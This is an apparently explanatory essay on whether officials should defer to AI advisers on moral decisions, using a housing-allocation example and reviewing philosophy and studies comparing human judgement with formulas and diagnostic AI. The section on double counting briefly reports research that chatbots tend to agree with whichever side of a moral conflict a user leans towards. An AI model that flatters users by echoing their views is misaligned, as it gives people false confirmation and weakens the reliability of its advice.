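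Knutzen argues in part that a society needs independent thinkers to correct its moral mistakes. When most people defer, one person's error can spread to everyone else. If fifty councils buy the same ranking program, a bad weight affects applicants in all fifty, and fewer officers form views of their own that might expose it. This concern remains when there are too many factors for any one officer to weigh, because officers can still disagree about particular weights.

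Knutzen accepts that high stakes can require deference. When less is at stake, people may accept some risk of error to judge for themselves, much as parents may raise their own children even if someone else would do it better. This comparison does not work well for officials. Parents have a special claim to raise their own children, but housing officers have no such claim to exercise their moral judgement on applicants.

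Knutzen also expects high-stakes cases to be fairly exceptional for most people, but a housing officer may have several a week. If the officer has good reason to defer in each of them, the result is the lasting deference that Knutzen warns against. Knutzen's suggestion that people can defer first and think later partly solves this problem. The officer could follow the ranking on the day, then review some of the files to see whether the ranking was right and why.

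### Losing the skill of judging

Going back over files would also give officers practice. *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), by the philosopher Shannon Vallor, examines what happens when people stop getting such practice. Sociologists used "deskilling" to describe how automation made the knowledge of machinists and other craft workers less valuable. Vallor suggested that technology could do something similar to moral skills, which people need to develop practical wisdom and good character. Vallor's examples were automated weapons, new media and social robots. Vallor thought these technologies could also improve moral skills, but that market and cultural forces were not pushing them that way.

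According to the moral deskilling argument, people learn to judge well by judging, but advice software leaves them less judging to do and they don't get enough practice elsewhere. Vallor offered moral deskilling as a hypothesis and illustrated it with examples, but did not measure anyone's skill.

Knutzen describes how deference might weaken moral reasoning. People reason about new cases with something like a mental map of moral considerations and how they relate. An answer taken on trust fills a gap in the map without showing how it connects to the rest. Knutzen cites psychological research in which people prompted to look for explanations became more likely to discover general rules. This supports the worry that new officers who start out with the ranking may never learn to judge, but it doesn't show that experienced officers would get worse.

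People often compare moral deskilling with pilots' loss of manual flying skill. Pilots find out immediately when they land badly, but a housing officer may never learn how the family that missed out on a flat would have fared in it. With so little feedback, years of practice may not have made officers much better at judging, in which case they have less skill to lose. They also make moral judgements outside work, which may preserve some of the skill.

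Researchers could test this directly by giving the software to some officers and not others, taking it away after a year, and having both groups decide the same files. Even without knowing the right answer to every file, they could check whether officers noticed a warning about a violent former partner, or treated applicants with identical needs alike.

Although nobody can weigh eighty factors in their head, officers who rely on software to do it may lose the skills they need to check its work, such as noticing that the list omits something important or that the formula doesn't suit a particular family. Without those skills, the power to override the software is of little use.

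The loss could be worse for a council than for a private person. If every officer learned the job from the software, nobody at the council could tell whether a vendor's value for *w* was sensible. Officers could keep in practice without making many more mistakes. In the earlier example, the officer got 30 pairs in 100 wrong and the software got 10 wrong. If officers decided 5 pairs in every 100 without the software, they would make one extra mistake on average (5 × 0.2). They could also practise on closed files, which would not affect any applicant.

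Software might even provide the training. In *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022) distinguish help during a decision from help beforehand, which could include training people to notice morally relevant features of a situation more quickly. They also warn that such assistants may lead users to decide without adequate reasons.

### Who answers for the decision

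Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, imagines a man, Adam, whose father is in a coma. With further treatment, the father would probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Without it he would probably die, and his organs could save three people. The father is a utilitarian philosopher who left no instructions, and Adam loves him. Adam consults an app that very accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethics experts, follows its recommendation, and sleeps well that night.

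Sparrow thinks Adam was shallow to let an app decide a moral dilemma for him. Using an app to work out mortgage payments, or trusting a good mechanic about a noise in the car, would not be shallow, because anyone could solve those problems for him. A moral dilemma, however, belongs to a particular person. Adam may want to believe that the app made the decision, but he is still responsible for it, and if he later decides it was wrong, he is the one who will feel remorse.

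Sparrow also argues that the force of moral advice depends partly on the life of the person who gives it, and that the most valuable advice comes from someone who has faced a similar dilemma. A machine has not lived a life, so on this view it lacks moral authority even if its answers match those of the experts.

The example is persuasive, but a lot of its force comes from Adam's tie to his father. The housing officer has no such tie to A or B, and ought to reach the same decision as any other officer with the same files. Adam's choice is also hard for reasons that have little to do with the number of factors. He can accept responsibility for the decision and still defer, because someone who will have to answer for a decision has good reason to look for the most reliable advice.

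People are somewhat more lenient with those who follow bad advice, but do not seem to excuse them. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) tested this with real money. Sixty people chose between keeping 100 points for themselves and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Some first read advice from a person or from GPT-4, which recommended either the selfish option or the generous one. The researchers then showed 633 people in the United States every combination of choice and advice. For each combination, they could spend up to 20 of their own 70 points on punishment, and every point they spent took 3 from the chooser. The researchers carried out a random sample of these punishments.

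The evaluators spent an average of 5.27 points on punishing selfish choices and 1.96 on generous ones. Advice changed how severely they punished selfishness:

| Advice the selfish chooser had read | Average points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| None | 5.41 |
| Be selfish, from a person | 4.35 |
| Be selfish, from AI | 4.33 |
| Be generous, from a person | 6.21 |
| Be generous, from AI | 6.03 |

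Selfish advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, with no detectable difference between advice from a person and advice from a machine. Leib and colleagues also asked the evaluators to divide responsibility on a scale from 0 (all the chooser's) to 100 (all the adviser's). When the chooser had followed selfish advice, the average was 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for an AI. So the evaluators placed most of the responsibility on the person who acted, as Sparrow would, but assigned a substantial share to the machine.

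The selfish option in this experiment was obvious without advice. People might be more forgiving of someone who followed advice on a question too complicated to judge alone. Evaluators punished selfish people most when they had gone against generous advice. Even generous people received slightly more punishment if they had ignored selfish advice from a person than if they had received no advice (2.24 points against 1.92). These results suggest that an official might follow a machine for self-protection, expecting more blame for a mistake made by overriding it than for the same mistake made by following it.

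Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, extend the argument about responsibility from actions to statements. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something commits the speaker to defending it with reasons. Most people who have considered the question think machines cannot be responsible for what they do. If so, machines cannot be responsible for what they assert either, and their outputs are not testimony. Brandom compares a person who reports that something is red with a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" at red things. The parrot may be just as accurate, but it works like a measuring instrument and makes no claim it could defend.

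Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine's output can justify a belief or an action only if a person vouches for it. That person does not always need to know how the machine works. It may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgement has watched the machine over time and found it reliable. People routinely depend on instruments in this way, usually without noticing that a manufacturer or regulator has vouched for the instruments.

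This argument still applies when nobody can weigh all the factors, because a person can vouch for the machine's record without repeating its calculations. It also applies to officials at least as much as to private persons. Sparrow and Flenady give the example of police who use a program's predictions to justify arresting members of a minority that has long suffered from excessive policing. Experts can vouch for the program's reliability, but people deciding whether the police should use it must also consider the history of policing and what the arrests would do. Likewise, a council needs someone to answer for both the accuracy of its rankings and how it uses them.

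Future machines might be able to answer for their decisions. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler (2025) argues that even if AI systems met all the standard criteria for moral agency without being conscious, there would still be grounds for requiring humans to make certain decisions. Such systems would differ from people in their moral status and capacity for feeling, which matters where relationships or responsibility are important. This objection would hold even if the machines judged perfectly, but it covers only some decisions. It most clearly applies to Adam's decision about his father, because of their relationship. Officers are supposed to treat applicants impartially, so the case for keeping a human in charge of housing decisions would have to rest mainly on responsibility.

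Keeping a human in charge does not guarantee that anyone can properly answer for the decision. Sparrow and Flenady warn against holding people responsible for outputs they had no way to assess. An officer with three minutes for each file and eighty columns to read is in that position. The council can put the officer's name on the decision, but it would be unfair to blame them for a fault in the ranking that they could not have found in three minutes.

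## Views on which the machine advises and the person still judges

Several philosophers who object to handing over moral judgement would keep the council's software but change what it does, or what the officer does with it. Their proposals range from an assistant that only asks questions to a rule under which the machine's recommendation usually settles the matter.

### An assistant that asks questions

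Landes and colleagues favour a Socratic assistant, proposed by the philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers. It is modelled on Socrates, who in Plato's dialogues questions other people's answers and seldom offers his own. The user would answer the moral question first, the assistant would test that answer with questions, and the user would then decide. Unlike Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser, the assistant would not work from a list of values, whether the user's or an expert's.

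Suppose the officer types that A should get the flat because A has waited longest. The assistant might ask why waiting matters so much, and whether the officer would still choose A if B had waited just as long. It could point out that the officer judged one home overcrowded by the legal standard and the other by how it looks in photographs. If the officer has assumed that B's children could easily change schools, it could ask for evidence. It could also mention that the officer has been at work for ten hours. The officer might then switch to B or stay with A for a better reason.

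Teachers have used simpler programs of this kind. One was about Dax Cowart, a badly burned man who insisted on his right to stop treatment. Students watched interviews with Cowart and his doctor, lawyer and mother. Every so often they had to say whether to grant Cowart's request, and the program then showed them material that might change their minds.

Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argues that AI could improve people morally more than human teaching can only if it aimed to make them better at deciding for themselves, rather than to change their behaviour directly. That is a sensible aim for teaching, but gradually improving an officer's reasoning does little for a family that wrongly loses its flat in the meantime.

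Questions can also steer the person answering them. Landes and colleagues note that asking someone whether they are sure they want the steak instead of the vegan pizza can be a way of telling them what to order. An assistant that keeps raising eviction and never mentions schooling is in effect telling the officer to give eviction more weight, and the officer may not notice.

Constant questioning also doesn't suit everyone who wants moral help. *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026) compared several chatbot personas as moral assistants. The Socratic persona did well on reasoning but poorly on emotional attunement. The researchers recommended a "Virtue Exemplar" persona as the default, switching to the Socratic one only when users ask to explore their values. Someone deciding about a dying parent would probably feel the lack of warmth more than a housing officer would.

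### Advice to think about

Landes and colleagues would let the adviser make statements as well as ask questions. They distinguish "authority machines", whose makers want users to follow the advice exactly, from "inspiration machines", which help users make up their own minds. As with MYCIN's explanations, the same sentence can serve as authority or as inspiration, depending on whether the user checks it.

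This kind of adviser can be useful even when it is unreliable. Landes and colleagues imagine a biologist, Sonja, whose colleague Rahij jokes whenever they meet that she has messed up the statistics in her new paper. One day the joke makes her think back over her analysis, and she finds a mistake. Rahij knew nothing about it, but that doesn't matter because Sonja checked for herself. Similarly, a bad ranking can lead an officer to notice that they forgot to look at the schooling column.

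Usually, though, Sonja would laugh off the remark. If it came from Billy, a colleague with a lot of training in statistics, she would have good reason to go back to her data. Even an adviser that only prompts people to think therefore needs enough credibility that they don't ignore it, but not so much that they simply obey. Landes and colleagues admit that their design goes against the usual practice of building assistants to make choices easier. An officer with three minutes per file may well treat a suggestion as an instruction, whatever the designers intended.

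### Judging first, then comparing

Under a principle called "epistemic heed," people should reason for themselves as much as they can while paying careful attention to what the machine recommends. Its defenders assume that the machine is the better judge. They have in mind a future superintelligence that would far outdo people at almost every intellectual task and would also have good aims. The principle is meant to reconcile two ideas about how to live with such a machine. The first is Aristotle's view that people flourish by exercising their reason, which suggests that they should do so as much as possible. The second is that the machine's opinions are more likely to be true, which suggests deferring whenever possible.

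An officer following this principle would choose between A and B before looking at the ranking. They would then look at it, try to understand the data and reasoning behind it, and compare it with their own judgment. If the two differed, the officer would seriously consider that they might have made a mistake and look for it. The officer would still make the decision, but would lean towards the machine's answer when it was clearly better.

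One objection is that this effort is wasted if the machine is right anyway. Defenders reply that the aim isn't to save effort, just as people go jogging even though there are faster ways to get about. But nobody is waiting for a jogger to arrive, while an extra hour on each file makes applicants wait longer. The officer could still keep the procedure for a few files, as practice. Judging first also makes the officer's opinion independent of the machine's.

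### One reason among others

This leaves open how much weight the officer should give the machine's recommendation. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) considers that question for expert fields such as medicine and finance, and defends a "total evidence" view, on which the user should weigh a reliable AI system's output along with their other reasons. The rival view, preemptionism, is that the output should replace the user's own reasons altogether.

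Preemptionism began as a view about human authorities. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, traces it to the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. In Zagzebski's version, once I learn what an authority believes, that fact replaces my other reasons on the subject rather than adding to them. A patient who hears a doctor's diagnosis of their rash can remember their own theory, but should no longer give it any weight.

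The main argument for this, like Enoch's, rests on the adviser's track record. If an adviser is right in 90 of every 100 yes-or-no cases, someone who overrules it in ten of them at random will be right in only 82 on average. Overruling helps only if the person can identify cases in which the adviser is usually wrong.

People can sometimes still judge for themselves when an authority advises them, because authorities don't know everything. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot had to plan a long flight. After careful calculation, Bocheński chose to fly at 9,500 feet. The instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet on a different route, gave no explanation and took off. Bocheński followed. The instructor knew the route by heart, but may not have known Bocheński's reasons, which may have been good.

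Some preemptionists make an exception for questions that a layperson can settle as well as the expert. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, someone who looks up on a clear night and sees nothing may trust their eyes. These preemptionists say the question has then left the astronomer's field of authority. Jäger finds this odd because it seems to follow that the astronomer also loses authority when someone does see the comet and so proves the prediction right.

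Lange thinks that replacing one's own reasons is riskier with machines than with people. A machine shows no hesitation, and its good record may lead users to assume that it has already considered whatever they know. Lange would therefore have users withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations, which might look like this in the housing office:

- The case falls outside the area in which someone has validated the system, for instance because the council tested it only on families and the applicant is single.
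- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same mistake.
- A person or another system of similar reliability disagrees.
- The officer has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider, such as a phone call that morning about a violent former partner.

Otherwise, the user defers. Although this view is described as weighing, it is a rule of following the machine by default, and on an ordinary file the officer would do exactly what a preemptionist would. The main difference is that the officer has to stay alert for exceptions. Lange hopes that this will preserve experts' skills and that it gives a reason for human oversight unrelated to who takes the blame. Whether such checking improves results in practice is a separate question.

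*The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* criticises attempts to soften preemptionism, partly because some cannot explain how a layperson could rationally keep disagreeing with an authority. Under Lange's rule, an officer who took that phone call can keep disagreeing. It is less clear whether the rule allows this for an officer who has read the same file as the software and simply thinks overcrowding should count for more. The software hasn't left anything out, so the fourth exception doesn't obviously apply. But this disagreement is about *w*, and a good record at predicting evictions does not show that a system has the right value for *w*. Lange's rule works much better for empirical deference than for foundational deference.

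In *To preempt or not to preempt*, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with the authority's.

### Six to one

Suppose the officer has to decide whether B has the stronger claim, and at first thinks "yes" and "no" equally likely. After reading the file, the officer favours "no" by 1.5 to 1, which is 60% confidence. An adviser that has worked independently favours "yes" by 9 to 1, or 90%. To combine the two opinions, the officer multiplies the odds for "yes":

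(1 ÷ 1.5) × 9 = 6

The odds are 6 to 1 for "yes", or about 86%. The officer has given full weight to their own judgement and still reached the answer they would have reached by deferring.

*Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) proposed this rule as a shortcut for people who cannot do a full probability calculation. If one person gives "yes" a probability of *p* and the other gives it *q*, the combined probability is *pq* / (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)). Here that is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06), or about 0.86.

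Many people would average the two figures instead, which gives 65%. But the combined figure should sometimes be higher than either person's own, and an average never is. If two people with different evidence are each 70% sure of something, each has found support that the other lacked, and multiplying makes them about 84% sure together. Pettigrew and Weisberg argue in *Jeffrey Pooling* that someone who reads two newspaper columns should end up with the same opinion whichever they read first, and that under some neutral assumptions only multiplication guarantees this. For opinions about objective chances, multiplying effectively adds the other person's evidence to one's own, as *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains.

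When two independent judges disagree on a yes-or-no question that starts at even odds, weighing their judgments together always favours the answer with the higher odds of being right. So if the adviser is a much better judge than the officer, weighing will rarely change the answer. But it does change how confident the officer should be, which can matter when one mistake is worse than the other. If wrongly answering "yes" would do eight times as much harm as wrongly answering "no", the officer should say "yes" only at odds better than 8 to 1. The officer would then say "yes" on the adviser's odds of 9 to 1, but "no" if weighing both judgments brought the odds down to 6 to 1.

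The answer itself can also change:

| Situation | Officer alone | Adviser | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, independent adviser | 1.5 to 1 for no | 9 to 1 for yes | 6 to 1 for yes |
| Weaker adviser | 1.5 to 1 for no | 1.2 to 1 for yes | 1.25 to 1 for no |
| Officer knows of a danger that the adviser missed | 18 to 1 for no | 9 to 1 for yes | 2 to 1 for no |
| Adviser's view rests entirely on a letter that the officer has already weighed | 1.5 to 1 for no | 9 to 1 for yes | 1.5 to 1 for no |

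In the last row, multiplying would count the letter twice, because the officer's 1.5 to 1 already takes it into account. The adviser's opinion therefore adds nothing. If the letter accounts for only part of the adviser's confidence, the officer can divide the combined odds by how strongly the letter favors "yes". With combined odds of 6 to 1, a letter that favors "yes" by 3 to 1 would leave 2 to 1, and one that favors it by more than 6 to 1 would change the answer to "no". Easwaran and colleagues accept that their rule needs adjusting when people share background knowledge.

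Preemptionists support their view by arguing that if the authority has already considered my reasons, adding them again would count them twice. Jäger replies that learning that an authority holds a belief partly for the same reason I do is itself new information. This seems right up to a point. If the officer skimmed the letter and a doctor finds it alarming, the doctor's reaction shows that the officer underrated it. The officer should then correct the value they gave the letter, but still count it only once.

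Chatbots make double counting easy. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) cites research by Cheng and colleagues, who found that language models tend to affirm both sides of moral conflicts. An adviser that would have agreed with either answer provides no evidence for the one it gave. Suppose the officer mentions leaning towards "no", and the chatbot agrees. If the officer treats this as a 9-to-1 opinion, their odds on "no" rise from 1.5-to-1 to 13.5-to-1, although they have learned nothing. Judging first helps little unless the officer also avoids revealing that judgement when asking the chatbot. Asking a second chatbot may help, since different models often disagree about everyday dilemmas, according to research by Sachdeva and van Nuenen cited in the same paper. But if the two disagree, the officer has to decide which one to give more weight.

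### Three factors out of forty

The officer also needs some basis for the 1.5 to 1. All these proposals assume that people can form a view of their own, or at least follow the adviser's reasons, and this is hardest when they most want help. Someone who cannot weigh forty factors together also cannot take in a full explanation of how they combine, because it would have to cover all forty.

In practice, the software will give a summary, which might list the risk of eviction, the children's schooling and safety at the current address as the main reasons for ranking B first. Suppose these three factors put B 25 points ahead. If the other thirty-seven together favour A by 10 points, B should get the flat. If they favour A by 40, A should. The three reasons would be equally true in both cases, so an officer who reads the summary understands those reasons but has to trust that the other factors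 do not outweigh them.

In one respect this is worse than deferring openly, because the officer may believe they have judged the case themselves. The Socratic assistant has the same problem, since a few well-chosen questions leave out as much as a short summary does. Human experts also summarise, and Jäger notes that they rely on background knowledge and technical vocabulary that novices typically cannot grasp.

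Defenders of these proposals can reply that the officer doesn't have to settle for a summary. For example, the forty factors could be split into eight groups of five, covering health, schooling, safety and so on. The officer can understand each group, compare the applicants on it, and then weigh eight results instead of forty. This loses nothing if the formula only adds up points, but it can fail when factors in different groups affect each other. A third-floor flat with no lift might lose a few points under "building", and an applicant's wheelchair might add a few under "health", but together they mean that the applicant cannot live there.

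The officer can also change a weight and see whether the answer changes. In the original example, this replaces sixteen scores with one question about priorities, whether *w* should be above or below about 2.2. This is probably the best of the replies, because the officer sees for themselves what the decision depends on.

But changing one weight at a time can be misleading. Suppose the council has set the weights of the first three factors at 2, so that B wins narrowly. Raising any one of them to 2.24 leaves B ahead, but raising all three puts A ahead, by 70.48 to 70.32. With forty weights there are far too many combinations for the officer to try, so software would have to search for the ones that change the result, and the officer would have to trust the search. A chatbot has no such weights to adjust, but the officer can change a fact in the file and ask again in a new conversation. Asking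 the chatbot which facts would change its answer is less useful, because that only produces another summary.

Finally, the officer can ask for the strongest case for A, which may turn up a factor that the summary left out. Lange similarly suggests that users put a neglected reason back to the AI and ask for an updated assessment. But a persuasive case for A is weak evidence that A should win, because a language model can write one for almost anybody, as the advisers in Park and colleagues' study showed. The officer should look for specific claims to check in the file, such as one about a missed hospital letter, and pay less attention to how convincing the case sounds.

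The officer must still trust that the list of factors is complete and that no important combination has been missed. With a fixed formula, the council can have someone spend a month checking this on behalf of every officer. A chatbot may bring up different factors each time, so checking one conversation gives much less assurance about the next.

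## Whether people or formulas weigh many factors better

Enoch's argument for deferring applies only if the adviser is wrong less often than the person. Psychologists have compared human judgment with formulas for more than seventy years. Which one does better depends partly on how the factors combine, even when there are too many for a person to keep in mind at once.

### Factors that interact

Factors interact when the effect of one depends on another. The case of the wheelchair user and the third-floor flat with no lift is a three-way interaction, and it becomes four-way if it also matters whether the applicant will need the wheelchair for three weeks or for life.

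Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, gave 30 academics bar graphs with incomplete descriptions and asked them to complete the descriptions to fit the graphs. The academics were slower and less accurate when four variables interacted than when three did, and with five they did no better than chance. A University of Queensland press release, *How much information is too much information?* (2005), quotes a typical comment from the four-variable stage: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back." In the same release, Halford warned that overloaded workers may switch to a simpler version of the task that leaves something out, especially when short of time. The housing officer who stopped after three factors did much the same.

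This was a small study with unfamiliar graphs, and experience probably helps. A housing officer may see "unsuitable for a wheelchair" as one fact rather than three. More importantly, Halford and colleagues tested interactions because people cannot easily break them into smaller steps, so the limit of about four does not apply to every list with more than four items. If factors add up, the officer can score medical need, write the number down and go on to overcrowding. Eighty such factors take ten times as long as eight, but no single step is harder.

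A scoring sheet may therefore let the officer do much of the weighing that seemed to require deference. The officer can see every score and check the total by hand, so there is no need to trust an adviser. Interactions between factors make a sheet unwieldy. Eight factors that add up need eight weights, but allowing every pair to interact would require another 28, and every group of three another 56. In practice, a council would write separate rules for the few interactions it knew about, such as never offering a wheelchair user an upstairs flat without a lift, and would miss any that nobody had thought of.

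### Formulas against experts

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared two ways of making predictions about people. In "clinical" prediction, an expert forms a judgement from the information. In "statistical" prediction, a formula weights each piece of information according to how past cases turned out, then adds up the results. Meehl reported that the formulas did better.

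Grove and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, combined 136 studies that compared experts with formulas at predicting human health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the formulas were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts in 6% to 16%. In the rest, neither had a clear advantage. A tie is a fairly good result for a formula, because it costs almost nothing to apply and always gives the same answer for the same inputs.

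Meehl's formulas had the best weights that statisticians could calculate. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) showed that much cruder weights were good enough. Dawes compared four ways of making the same predictions: human judges, formulas that copied each judge's own weights, formulas with random weights, and formulas with equal weights. The random weights varied in size, but every factor still counted in the right direction. The figures below are correlations between the predictions and what happened, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

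| What they predicted | Judges | Copies of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
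| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat the judges in all five studies, and even random weights did at least as well as the judges on average. Some of these comparisons are weaker, because the judges who predicted grades were students themselves and the 0.19 for the admissions committee is based on only 23 people. But the 29 judges in the first study were clinical psychologists answering a question from their own field, and only 5 of them did better than equal weights.

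Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which factors to look at but bad at combining them. In a study by the psychologist Hillel Einhorn, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, scored several features of each biopsy, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings were almost useless for predicting how long the patients would live, but a formula that combined the doctors' scores for the separate features did predict survival.

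The ellipses' factors interacted. The experimenters gave each ellipse a number for size, elongation and greyness, multiplied the numbers in pairs and added the three products. An ellipse with 5, 5 and 5 was worth 75, while one with 9, 5 and 1 was worth 59, although both sets of numbers add up to 15. Simply adding the numbers ignores this difference, but it still reached 0.97. It worked because a higher number on any dimension made an ellipse more valuable, whatever the other two were. Addition can go badly wrong when a factor helps in some cases and hurts in others. For example, living near relatives is an advantage for most housing applicants but a danger for someone escaping a violent brother.

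The philosophers Bishop and Trout argue from research of this kind that experts should sometimes defer to a formula simple enough for a bright eight-year-old to work out. Since the expert can work out such a formula too, these studies are good evidence for using a scoring sheet and sticking to the total, but much weaker evidence for trusting a machine whose workings the officer cannot follow.

### Why a copy of the judge beats the judge

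It seems odd that a formula could do better than a person by using that person's own weights. Psychologists call this bootstrapping, which has nothing to do with the bootstrapping problem that Giubilini and Savulescu describe. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* explains it with an equation from a theory known as the lens model. Leaving out one term for now, the equation is:

accuracy = match × predictability × consistency

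- **Accuracy** is the correlation between the person's judgements and the outcome.
- **Match** is how well the person's weights agree with the weights that predict the outcome best.
- **Predictability** is how well the factors can predict the outcome when they have those best weights.
- **Consistency** is how closely the person sticks to their own weights from one case to the next.

Suppose an officer predicts which applicants will lose their current homes within a year. The officer's match is 0.9, the predictability is 0.7 and the officer's consistency is 0.8, so the officer's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.50. The match and predictability are the same for a formula that copies the officer's weights, but its consistency is exactly 1, so its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63.

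The officer loses accuracy by wavering. They might rate the same file high risk in the morning and moderate risk after a difficult phone call in the afternoon, though the family's chance of eviction has not changed. The formula removes the wavering and keeps everything else, including any mistakes in the weights. In this example, the wavering lowers accuracy more than the mistakes do. An officer who learned the perfect weights but wavered as much as before would reach only 0.56.

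This supports derivative deference. The results of a formula with the officer's own weights may match the officer's priorities more closely than the officer's unaided decisions do. The officer could get the same benefit by writing the weights down and using them on every file.

The missing term covers anything useful that the person knows and the weighted sum leaves out. When the officer departs from their usual weights, they may be wavering, or they may have noticed something. If these departures have a correlation of *C* with the part of the outcome that the best formula fails to predict, the full equation adds this to the officer's accuracy:

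*C* × √(1 − consistency²) × √(1 − predictability²)

With the figures above, that comes to about 0.43 × *C*, so the officer does better than the copy once *C* is greater than about 0.29. An officer who departs from the formula because of a call about a violent former partner may well do better than the formula, but probably won't if the reason is that an applicant was rude.

Karelaia and Hogarth, in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined lens-model results for 259 sets of tasks from 78 papers and found that people's judgements were fairly accurate on average. The formulas were often compared with reasonably good judges, and the gap between the two in a particular office could be small.

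### Doctors and diagnostic rules

Medicine provides the best evidence against a general policy of following the formula. In *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment*, Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015) reviewed 31 studies of rules that estimate from signs and symptoms whether a patient has a disease. The studies covered 13 conditions and included 46 comparisons between a rule and doctors judging the same patients.

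In 36 comparisons, the rule and the doctors missed about the same proportion of cases. The rule missed more in 8 and fewer in only 2, and in those 2 it also raised more false alarms. Sanders and colleagues concluded that the rules are rarely better than doctors. That is slightly harsh, because the rule raised fewer false alarms in 9 of the 36 ties. Even so, the rules did much worse here than the formulas in Dawes's studies.

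One possible explanation is that the doctors had more information. Dawes claimed only that formulas do better than people when both use the same information and someone has turned it into numbers. A doctor at the bedside can also see that a patient looks grey and is struggling to speak, which would show up in the lens model as a high value of *C*. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Sanders and colleagues mention earlier research in which formulas did better even when clinicians collected whatever information they liked.

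Sanders and colleagues think most of the differences come from the threshold each side uses. A doctor who sends every patient with chest pain for tests will miss very few heart attacks but frighten a lot of healthy people. A rule with a higher threshold will miss more heart attacks and frighten fewer healthy people, even if it is just as good at telling the sick from the healthy. Choosing between them means deciding how many needless tests are acceptable to avoid missing one heart attack, and that requires more than counting errors.

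The studies also tested each rule on its own. A doctor who sees the rule's result before deciding might do better or worse than the rule or an unaided doctor.

### When the machine chooses the factors too

Dawes thought a formula could not replace experts in deciding what to look for. Language models have weakened that claim. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI system started with two or three sentences about the patient and could then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

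A separate language model had the full case file and gave out only what the doctor or system requested. If either ordered a test that was not in the file, this model made up a result consistent with the case, so that a missing result would not reveal which tests mattered. Another model compared the final answer with the published diagnosis and counted it as correct if it would have led to largely the same treatment. Doctors also graded a sample of the answers, and their grades mostly matched the model's.

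Nori and colleagues at Microsoft built MAI-DxO, a system in which a language model plays a panel of five doctors. For example, one keeps a list of the most likely diseases, and another argues against the leading diagnosis. Running on OpenAI's o3 model, the system diagnosed 80% of cases correctly, compared with 20% for practising doctors with a median of 12 years' experience.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a larger version of the study, which appeared in *Science* in October 2026. This time the doctors could consult reference materials. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing Than Real Doctors* gives the results:

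| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 304 difficult journal cases | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The doctors were generalists working alone. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that hospitals usually give cases this hard to specialists or teams, and the study included neither. Most of the system's accuracy came from the underlying model rather than the panel of imaginary doctors, since OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 78.9% on the journal cases with only a short prompt.

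The emergency cases are closer to ordinary medicine, but they were written simulations based on selected hospital records. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026), clinicians who reviewed 71 of the records corrected the diagnosis in 13 of them. If the unreviewed records contain errors at a similar rate, the scoring must have rejected some right answers and accepted some wrong ones.

An earlier study in *Science* tested an OpenAI reasoning model on real emergency cases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers from the hospital and Harvard Medical School graded the model's diagnoses at three points between a patient's arrival and admission. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026). Microsoft plans to work with the same hospital and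 will next test how well its own system sorts patients in emergency waiting rooms, Lapid reported in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*.

These results support deference in a way that the older ones do not. A doctor can apply Dawes's method with pencil and paper, but cannot do a language model's calculations that way. If the model really is right twice as often, a doctor working alone who wants that accuracy has to trust it. But the studies do not show how much of the advantage comes from weighing factors. A system trained on text about thousands of rare diseases may do better because that text covered one the doctor has never seen. That kind of advantage would extend to moral decisions only when they depend on specialist facts.

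### Decisions with no outcome to predict

All these studies had something to check the judgements against, such as a grade, a date of death, a published diagnosis or the value of an ellipse. There may be nothing to check a moral verdict against. The council can find out whether a family it turned down was later evicted, but no later event will show whether that family should have had the flat.

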